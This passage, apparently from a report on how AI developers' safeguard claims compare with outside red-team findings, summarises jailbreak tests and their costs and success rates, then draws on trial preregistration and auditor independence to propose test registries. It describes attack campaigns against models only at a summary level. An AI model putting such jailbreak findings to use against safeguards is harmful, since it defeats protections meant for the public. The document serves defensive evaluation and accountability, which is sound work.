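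Each company therefore found weaknesses in some of the other's models that it did not find to the same degree in its own. Rivalry could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary development. A company tends to design its tests around the same kinds of misuse it trains its models to resist, which gives its own models an advantage. A competitor's tests are useful because they are more likely to cover attacks that the developer didn't think of.

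The exercise has little bearing on current products because the models are now several generations old. Some safeguards were also off, so the results did not show how well the complete systems would have resisted misuse. The exercise did show that two direct competitors could give each other access and publish unfavourable findings.

### Evidence against a simple charge of overstatement

OpenAI published the institute's results for two models in a row and disclosed that nobody outside the company had verified its fix for GPT-5.5. Developers that routinely exaggerated would have little reason to publish such results. These disclosures gave readers the information, though they may also serve a developer's interests, since the institute can publish its own findings and an omission would look bad.

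Some strong developer claims have also held up in outside tests. FAR.AI made 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 in July and found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's bounty before the launch had not produced one either. This is only limited support for Anthropic's claim, because the company had added a new classifier after the suspension, so FAR.AI tested slightly different safeguards. The institute's more skilled attackers had also made some progress before the launch.

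Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic deployed classifiers against universal jailbreaks in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system that July. The difference between these companies and xAI or Google is therefore at least partly a difference in protection, not just in how carefully each company describes its safeguards.

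### What outsiders gain from their findings

Outside testers have interests of their own. Someone who bypasses a famous model's safeguards may win a bounty, attract customers or become well known, while a report that the safeguards held rarely makes the news. Researchers who depend on donations or grants also benefit when the problem they study looks urgent.

FAR.AI has a more specific interest in its results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it suggested that governments could require FAR.AI's minimum standard when they buy AI systems. A large gap between the best and worst models strengthens the case for such a standard. FAR.AI also tests models for developers, who might want help meeting the standard.

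The same announcement goes further than FAR.AI's technical findings by stating that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". But $58 was the average cost of finding a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, and none of them reached the threshold for biological weapons. The discrepancy may be loose writing by somebody summarising a long document, but it made the finding sound more dramatic, just as xAI's phrase "stays robust" made its own figure sound better.

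FAR.AI also made exaggeration easier to detect by publishing its grader's error rates, its alternative cost estimates and a long list of limitations, and by letting the companies check a full version for factual errors before publication. It also reported that two of the four models had resisted every attack, although failures in all four would have drawn more attention.

Other outsiders also have reasons to be gentle with developers. OpenAI prefers red-teamers it has worked with before, so a firm that wants more work may hesitate to embarrass it, though a good contract can reduce that pressure. The AI Security Institute isn't selling anything, but it needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release. A developer may also summarise an outside tester's findings itself, as OpenAI did in its cards, and so can choose the wording and emphasis.

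An outside figure can be wrong in either direction. Independent critics have more reason to make safeguards look weak, and testers who rely on a developer have more reason to make them look strong. The developer's exaggeration may therefore not account for the whole difference between its figure and an outside one.

### Why these comparisons cannot measure average bias

The comparisons above can't show how much developers' conflicts of interest shift their figures on average, mainly because each gap combines any bias with differences in method. Method alone can make a large difference. FAR.AI ran two searches of Grok 4.5 with the same requests, grader and threshold. The random attacks imply an average ASR of at least 0.95%, and the expert-guided attacks imply one of at least 11.6%, about 12 times as high.

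The models tested are also not a random sample. Outsiders prefer to test famous models, or ones they suspect are weak, and they may not publish dull results. Developers decide who gets early access. The published comparisons could therefore show either less disagreement than is typical or far more.

There are also too few cases to estimate how often developers' claims are overstated. If someone checked the claims for four randomly chosen models and found two of them overstated, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all such claims that are overstated would run from about 15% to 85%. The actual evidence is even weaker, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come from one company, share much of their safeguard design and faced the same government testers.

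Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a larger collection of outside tests, covers 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and the company says it publishes every result. Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single attempt at misuse succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, this was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical misuse. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which prevents developers from training their models on them but also makes the test hard for developers to repeat.

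Fifty-four outside results would not be enough to measure bias without a comparable developer figure for each. A proper study would choose models at random and have the developer and an outside team each run the same attacks on the same configuration, without seeing the other's results. A third party would then grade both sets of answers by one standard. If the developers' figures were still consistently lower, differences in method could not explain the gap.

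## Preregistration in clinical trials and in safeguard tests

Preregistration means filing a dated plan of a study, including its main measure and analysis, before anyone knows the results. A company that preregisters a test of its own product still has a conflict of interest, but readers can compare what it planned with what it published. Medical researchers have preregistered trials on a large scale for about twenty years, and several studies have examined how well this works. AI developers could adopt the practice, but they would probably run into some of the same failures.

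### What a trial registry records

A trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a clinical trial, ideally before the first patient joins. The US National Library of Medicine maintains the largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists what an entry must contain: the trial's purpose, design, locations and recruitment status, the rules on who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. An outcome is something the researchers will measure, such as deaths within five years, and the primary outcome decides whether the trial counts as a success. The registry also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so anyone can see what the researchers had planned before the trial began.

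Few researchers registered their trials at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that it would make advance registration a condition of publication, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. Many journals still published unregistered trials. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of earlier studies, estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

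A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices, and required sponsors (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for the trials) to post summary results on the registry. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) explains that results are generally due within a year after researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome. A sponsor seeking approval for a new product or a new use can delay them by up to another year. The law leaves out most early safety trials and all purely observational studies. By a preliminary count, it covers fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

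### Antidepressant trials in print and at the regulator

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

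| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Doctors who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive (94%). The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials positive (51%). The drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full data, and the gap for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had turned them down.

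Readers of system cards are in much the same position as those doctors.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, they had accurately reported 11% of negative trials (4 of 37, compared with 3 of 36 in the original study). Journals also exaggerated the newer drugs' effects about half as much as the older drugs'.

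Six of the other eight negative trials were never published. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article, which used a different method from the original analysis to account for patients who had dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant with that method but would not have been with the original one. A developer could do something similar by pooling two safeguard tests and changing the grader.

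According to the follow-up, the new registration rules played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

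Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a fall (p = 0.0005), but other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to add benefit. The government institute also became more directly involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, though they think some other explanations are unlikely. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods.

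Their list of trials suggests another possible explanation, which is that the earlier trials more often measured outcomes a drug may be able to improve without preventing any deaths, such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery. These were the primary outcomes in 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only 4 of the 25 later ones. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share with a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

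The later trials' other measures provide the best evidence that registration mattered. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that was not the primary outcome. If they had not been required to name a primary outcome in advance, they could have presented one of these benefits as the main finding, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. A developer that has run several jailbreak tests can likewise choose afterwards which one to call its main result.

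### Outcomes that changed between plan and article

Registration achieves little unless somebody compares the plan with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. Each comparison took between one and seven hours.

They found that 58 of the 67 articles (87%) broke reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. The guidelines allow researchers to change their outcomes if they disclose the change. Many of the breaches involved secondary outcomes. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. The articles on 13 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome.

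These changes don't always make a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could check, although the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 articles, and the journals published 23 letters (40%). The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. Registration made it possible to find the discrepancies, but it didn't make the journals correct them. A registry for AI tests would need someone whose job is to compare each plan with the published result, and a place outside the developer's control to publish any differences.

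Even an accurately reported trial can have a misleading summary. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, a study of 105 depression trials, found 15 negative trials that journals had published as negative, five of which had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked. Similarly, a developer that preregisters a safeguard test could still write a flattering introduction to its system card.

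### Late and missing results

Many sponsors also missed the legal deadline for posting results. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of the trials (1,722) and on time or late for 63.8% (2,686), leaving 1,523 with no results on the registry.

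Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, even though companies usually have more money at stake. After adjusting for other differences, their odds were about three times as high. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with only 31.4% reported on time. A conflict of interest is therefore only one reason why results go missing. Sponsors with many registered trials also did much better, which suggests that experience helps. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

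More recent figures are somewhat better. On 30 March 2026, the FDA (2026) reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack the required results. According to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026), 29.6% of eligible trials had none of the required results. The figure for 2019 was 36.2%, but the two counts may not be comparable. The FDA counted trials it considered "highly likely" to fall under the law, as Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains.

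The FDA can fine a sponsor roughly $10,000 for each day that results are late. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

DeVito and colleagues blame the poor compliance mainly on this lack of enforcement. Califf and colleagues, who include FDA officials, reply that sponsors usually comply once they get a warning. Both could be right, since the FDA has warned very few sponsors. A rule may also have some effect without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that researchers had posted summary results for 46% of trials, compared with 77% of trials under a legal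 or funder's mandate. The two groups may differ in other ways, though.

### The PREP-Eval protocol for AI tests

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapted preregistration to AI. They complain that recent system cards say very little about why the developer chose the tests it reported, or whether it ran others. Their protocol has six phases:

1. The evaluators write down the purpose of the test, the system they will examine, and what would count as success.
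2. They compare the available methods, justify their choice and specify how they will analyse the data. For red-teaming, they decide whether people or programs will produce the attacks.
3. They draw up a timetable and budget, ask others for comments, and deposit the plan in a repository that records the date.
4. They run small pilots, document any changes that these lead to, and then collect the full data.
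5. They carry out the planned analysis, estimate its uncertainty and look into unusual results.
6. They write a final report that explains every departure from the plan, and deposit it alongside the original.

Evaluators can go back to an earlier phase at any point, as long as they keep the original plan. In red-teaming, Carro and colleagues want evaluators to estimate risk from how likely and how serious the faults are, not just to find as many as possible. A long list of jailbreaks shows that a system has weaknesses, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

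The protocol allows evaluators to keep the registration private. This may be sensible for a test about biological weapons, but a developer could then register a plan, get a bad result and never mention either. A registry could prevent this by immediately publishing the title, date and owner of every entry and releasing the rest later.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six examples. Five apply it to other researchers' completed studies, including a red-teaming of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the sixth is hypothetical. These examples show that evaluators can fill in the forms, but not that preregistration would change what a developer publishes. Carro and colleagues also report that the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it preregisters evaluations to speed up its work without losing quality.

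They also admit that the protocol could do more harm than good when time is very short, and that it may not suit everything a large developer does with its most advanced models. Safeguard tests just before a launch often involve both tight deadlines and a large developer's most advanced models. A developer could save time by preparing most of the plan long before the model is ready.

### A sample registration for one safeguard test

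The table below is a possible entry for a test of an imaginary system, Model X. All the details are invented.

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim to be tested | Skilled outsiders cannot find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of Model X in 400 hours. |
| System and layers | The launch version of 1 March, through the public interface, with refusal training and all classifiers on. The developer records account bans but does not enforce them during the test. |
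| Requests | 60 harmful requests written by two outside biologists. A third party holds them all, gives 20 to the attackers for practice and keeps 40 back for scoring. |
| Attackers | Ten experienced red-teamers, chosen and paid by an outside laboratory, with 40 hours each. They have ordinary customer access and the developer's written usage policy, and may change their attacks freely. |
| Scoring | Each attacker submits one final attack. The laboratory tries it five times on each of the 40 requests, and it works on a request if any of the five answers gives harmful help. |
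| Grader | A named version of a language model with fixed instructions. Two biologists recheck every answer it marks as harmful and 200 randomly chosen answers it marks as harmless. The report gives both error rates. |
| Universal jailbreak | An attack that works on at least 30 of the 40 requests (75%). |
| Main measure | The share of the 40 requests on which one attack works. The laboratory chooses the attack that did best on the practice requests. |
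| Other measures | The number of universal jailbreaks among the ten final attacks, and the share of 1,000 harmless biology questions that the system refuses. |
| Stopping rule | The test ends when the attackers have used all 400 hours, even if one of them succeeds on the first day. |
| Publication | Within 60 days of the last attempt, whatever the result, and earlier if the developer mentions the test in public. The report leaves out working attacks and harmful answers. |
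| Amendments | The registry shows each change with its date and reason next to the original text. Any analysis added after scoring begins carries the label "exploratory". |

Several of these rules keep the developer from making decisions in its own favor once results come in. If it could end the test at any time, it might stop after 100 hours without a universal jailbreak and truthfully report that nobody had found one. If it could choose the threshold afterwards, it could pick 75% instead of 70% so that an attack that worked on 28 of the 40 requests would not count as universal.

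The main measure uses requests the attackers have never seen, so it shows whether the attack works beyond the examples they used to develop it. Choosing the headline attack by its practice results keeps luck in the final scoring from affecting the choice.

If a test doesn't enforce account bans, the system is easier to attack than it would be for a real criminal. A developer might reasonably object, and could register a second test that enforces them. The plan would then show which figure belongs to which test.

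A registration could also list the assumptions behind the claim. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review them. Their examples mostly concern tests of dangerous abilities, but safeguard tests rest on similar assumptions. For Model X, one assumption is that real attackers are no more skilled or patient than ten professionals with a week each. This may be reasonable for a lone criminal but quite wrong for a government.

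### Committing to secret attacks with a hash

A developer can't publish working attacks in a registry, but readers need to know that it didn't change its attack set after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, solves much of this problem. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters.

A developer with a file of 2,000 secret attacks could publish the file's hash, a string calculated from its contents, in its registration before the test and keep the file private. After the test, it would give the file to a trusted reviewer, who would recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. If the developer had deleted one attack, or even changed a comma, the two hashes would differ. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

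The string also reveals almost nothing about the attacks, unless the file is short or predictable. An outsider could then guess its contents, hash the guess and see whether the strings match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. It could also publish a separate hash for each attack, with a different random number in each. It could then reveal a single attack after fixing the fault it exploited, and anyone could verify that the attack had been in the original set.

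A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. The attacks in it might be weak, or the developer might have trained its safeguards on them. The developer might also have registered hashes for ten attack sets and revealed only the set with the best result, so a registry has to show every hash a developer deposits.

Someone therefore has to look at the attacks themselves. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for doing this at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. Authors would publish their test material if that was safe, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If even private review was impossible, they could mention the result as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model's safeguards were adequate. The proposal covers only conference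 papers, not system cards that developers publish on their own websites, but a registry for safeguard tests could adopt the same rule.

### What zero successes can show

A registered test may end without a single successful attack. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the true success rate could still be. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about

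3/n.

The rule follows from the chance that every attempt fails, which is (1 − p)^n if each succeeds with probability p. The upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln(0.05), or 3.0. After 300 failed attempts, the limit is therefore about 1%. To claim a success rate below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 failures in a row.

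The sample size in this formula should be the number of attackers, because the registered claim is about whether skilled people can find a universal jailbreak. The Model X test included ten. If all ten failed, the rule would give an upper limit of 3/10, or 30%, and the exact formula would give 26%, so as many as a quarter of similar attackers might still succeed in 40 hours. Getting the limit down to 1% would take about 300 attackers and 12,000 hours. The laboratory would make 2,000 scoring attempts (10 attacks × 40 requests × 5 tries), but using that number would give a misleadingly low limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, because the attempts use only ten attacks and so are not independent.

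The same rule works for events over time. Anthropic reported that its bug bounty for Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If participants found such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the upper limit on that rate would be about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. The rate would probably change as participants learned more about the system, so this is only a rough guide.

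FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks from its toolkit on GPT-5.6 Sol, and none was a universal jailbreak. This puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of universal jailbreaks in the toolkit, but the limit applies only to the kind of attack sampled. More attacks from the same toolkit would have lowered the figure without showing whether other methods could succeed. Experts at the AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks with other methods.

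### Attacks that nobody can script in advance

Nobody can write down adaptive attacks beforehand, so some researchers might conclude that preregistration suits only fixed attack sets. If developers had to register every attack, they might choose fixed sets, which are easier to describe but usually make weaker tests.

But a plan can specify the testing process and let the attackers choose their attacks. The entry for Model X states how many attackers there will be, their experience, their access and hours, and how the laboratory will score what they produce. The attackers can keep a dated log of what they tried, which the third party holds in confidence.

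Carro and colleagues answer a similar objection, that preregistration prevents exploration, by saying that researchers may depart from the plan if they explain why. If an attacker testing Model X noticed an unexpected weakness in chemistry, the laboratory should investigate it and report it as an exploratory finding, leaving the registered result for biology unchanged.

### Private trial runs

A developer could also run a test privately and register it only after seeing a good result. For instance, it could try ten sets of attacks and register the one with the lowest success rate. Hiding a test is much easier in AI than in medicine, because a developer can finish a safeguard test overnight on its own computers, while a clinical trial needs patients, doctors and hospital staff, who all know that it took place.

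Carro and colleagues suggest having reviewers comment on the plan before the test. If the reviewers require even small changes, such as different requests or another grader, the developer can't submit results it already has. The plan for Model X goes further, because the developer never sees the requests and doesn't choose the attackers. A private trial run with other material would therefore predict the registered result much less reliably.

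A third party could also keep a log of every safeguard test. Each time the developer ran one, its software would automatically send the third party the date, model version, attack set hash and score. The final report would have to give the number of earlier tests in the same domain and the range of their scores. The rest of the log could stay confidential, since developers need to run many rough tests while fixing faults, and publishing every failure might discourage them from doing so.

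A developer could still run a test outside the log, but someone would have to deliberately bypass the logging software, and colleagues might notice. Without a log, staff can drop a disappointing test without breaking any rule.

### Models and methods that keep changing

Developers update their models and classifiers often, sometimes within days of a reported jailbreak. By the time a laboratory finishes a 400-hour test, the tested version may no longer be on sale. Test methods also change, and a developer that improves its test may be unable to compare new results with old ones.

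OpenAI ran into this second problem with one of its own forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimated how often the model would produce prohibited content in ordinary use. Such a forecast resembles a preregistration because the company commits to a figure before it can know the answer. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it had since changed its forecasting method so much that the earlier estimates were "infeasible to fairly validate".

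OpenAI makes these forecasts by taking past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model write the final answer again, and labelling the new answers automatically. The GPT-5.5 estimates covered everyday conversations, not jailbreaks. OpenAI disclosed the problem and said it would prioritise being able to make such checks in future. It also tested the revised method on GPT-5.5 by comparing simulated conversations with real ones, and the typical error was a factor of 1.2. This is encouraging for later forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the original GPT-5.5 forecast was right.

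A preregistered plan could have required OpenAI to keep a working copy of the old method until it had checked the forecast. The plan for a safeguard test could likewise require the developer to report results from both the old and new tests whenever it changes its attack set or grader. If the attack success rate for the same model version is 4% on the old test and 9% on the new one, readers will know that the new test is harder and won't mistake the difference for a decline in the safeguards.

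Developers update their models often, so they need a shorter form of registration. A developer could register one standard plan for a series of models, then add a brief entry for each version with its date and the layers that changed. The plan would also list the changes that require a new test. Retraining the model or replacing a classifier should probably require one, but adding a button to the app should not. The developer would identify the version tested in each published result, and after a change that required a new test, it could no longer present the old result as describing the current product.

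## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from finance and pollution control

In the plan for Model X, an outside laboratory runs the test. If the developer chooses and pays the laboratory, the laboratory has a conflict of interest too, because it could lose the next contract if it reports an unwelcome result. Financial auditors have the same conflict. Listed companies in the United States have hired and paid them since the 1930s, and later reforms tried to make them more independent without changing who pays them. The Indian state of Gujarat tested a more radical change, in which polluting factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

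### How an attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement by an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, on whether a specific claim holds against stated criteria. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* sets out how this works. The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed US companies. An attestation usually goes as follows:

1. The company's managers make a written claim and accept responsibility for it. They can't base it solely on the practitioner's work.
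2. The managers select the criteria for judging the claim. These must be unbiased, measurable, complete and relevant, and readers must have access to them.
3. The practitioner gathers evidence. Evidence from outside the company, or that the practitioner has seen in person, counts for more than managers' answers.
4. The managers sign a letter, which may state that they have disclosed everything they know that contradicts the claim.
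5. The practitioner signs a report with a conclusion and any significant reservations. If the managers significantly restrict the work, the practitioner should generally give no opinion or withdraw.

The letter would be useful in safeguard testing because a developer that published one good result and left out four bad ones could not honestly sign it.

Practitioners offer three kinds of attestation engagement. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) explains them using an imaginary day care centre. The law requires two carers for every ten young children, and the centre advertises that it has three for every eight. Parents and regulators want to know whether the advertised ratio is true.

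In an examination, the accountant looks for when the claim is most likely to be false, perhaps early mornings and school holidays. She might compare staff rosters with payroll and attendance records, and visit without warning. If the evidence is good enough, she signs an opinion that the centre kept to its ratio in all material respects. Accountants call this reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty.

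A review involves less work. The accountant mostly asks the managers questions and checks whether the figures are plausible, for example whether the payroll is large enough for the number of children. She then gives limited assurance, which means she states only that she is not aware of any important correction the claim needs.

For agreed-upon procedures, the centre and the accountant agree on an exact list of checks. She might compare the roster with the attendance register at 10 a.m. on 40 specified days and report that the centre met its ratio on 38 of them. She gives no opinion about the rest of the year. The PCAOB's *AT Section 201* makes the people who agreed to the checks responsible for deciding whether those checks are sufficient.

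The hypothetical centre ends up with an agreed-upon procedures engagement because its managers have no reasonable basis for making the claim themselves. A company that hires an accountant must still check its own claims first.

An outside red team that tests a model for an agreed number of hours and reports what it found is doing something close to what auditors call agreed-upon procedures. A customer who reads that "independent experts tested our safeguards" could easily mistake the red team's work for an opinion that the safeguards work.

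### Why an outside auditor can still have a conflict

The inequality for developers, G > q × L, also applies to auditors. In an invented example, an audit firm makes $50,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for ten years. If the client would leave over an unwelcome report, a lenient report is worth about $500,000 to the firm. If leniency has a 2% chance of being exposed and exposure would cost the firm $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so the firm has a financial incentive to be lenient.

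If regular outside checks raised the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected loss would rise to $1 million and leniency would no longer be profitable. If a third party assigned the firm its clients, the firm would gain almost nothing from a lenient report unless the client offered a bribe.

Auditors can also be biased without meaning to be. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

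### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had concealed debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief. According to the opening statement at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, more than 4,000 employees lost their jobs and $70 billion in wealth vanished.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron's accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) described an internal investigation for Enron's board, which concluded that Andersen did not seem to have met its professional responsibilities in the audits, or its duty to tell the board about weak controls over deals with the partnerships. Andersen had earned $5.7 million from work connected with those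 partnerships.

An Andersen partner called the report "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's leaders and board, and the board did have an interest in blaming its auditor. Andersen's fees gave it a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that money caused the audit failure, since auditors also miss problems through poor work.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. Andersen lost far more than Enron had paid it. The threat of such a loss may be a weak deterrent if exposure seems unlikely, and it may deter the firm more than the individual partners who depend on one large client.

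### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

The U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Its main changes to auditing were these:

- Auditors may no longer sell their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems. Most other services need approval in advance.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to somebody else after five years, although the firm can keep the client.
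- A committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- The PCAOB registers and inspects audit firms, investigates them and can punish them. It inspects the largest firms every year.

The first two changes reduce what an auditor or partner gains by pleasing a client, and inspections raise the chance of exposure. But the audited company still pays, and its directors may not want bad news either. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator recommended requiring companies to change audit firms regularly. Congress ordered a study of the idea instead of adopting it.

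The evidence on whether these reforms worked is mixed. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial trouble before the reforms and found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned from other services and its willingness to warn that a client might fail. This casts some doubt on the case for banning those services, although such warnings are only one sign of an independent audit.

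Mandatory partner rotation also seems to have done little to improve audits. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) found no evidence that audits of US companies got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that they improved when a new partner took over.

The evidence for public inspection of auditors is better. Gipper, Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies whose audit firms were first inspected at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began. This suggests that investors trusted the accounts more, though their trust could be mistaken.

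NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, calls the system for setting and overseeing these standards "relatively effective" but acknowledges that it has critics. The overall effect of Sarbanes-Oxley is hard to measure because so much changed at once. Andersen's collapse alone might have made other auditors more careful.

### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

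Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict of interest, one of which examined a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's internal monitoring team judged the debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

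The other study compared ratings of the same corporate borrowers by two agencies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was randomised, so something else might explain part of the difference, but both results are what one would expect if fees influence judgments.

### The Gujarat experiment

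Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, though a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

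Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

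- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900 per plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700, which kept the average at $900.

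Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates (fine particles in smoke), auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in the top quarter of the permitted range, where readings are legal but not suspiciously low. The re-checks found 19% in that range.

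Across all pollutants, 55.7% of re-checked readings at plants in the old system were within the limits, but auditors had reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher. In the new system, this excess was smaller by 23.4 points, or about 80%. An excess of about five points remained, and auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors. The firms' reporting depended on who chose and paid them and whether anybody checked.

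About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, reports a 28% fall, but the journal article gives the fall only in standard deviations.

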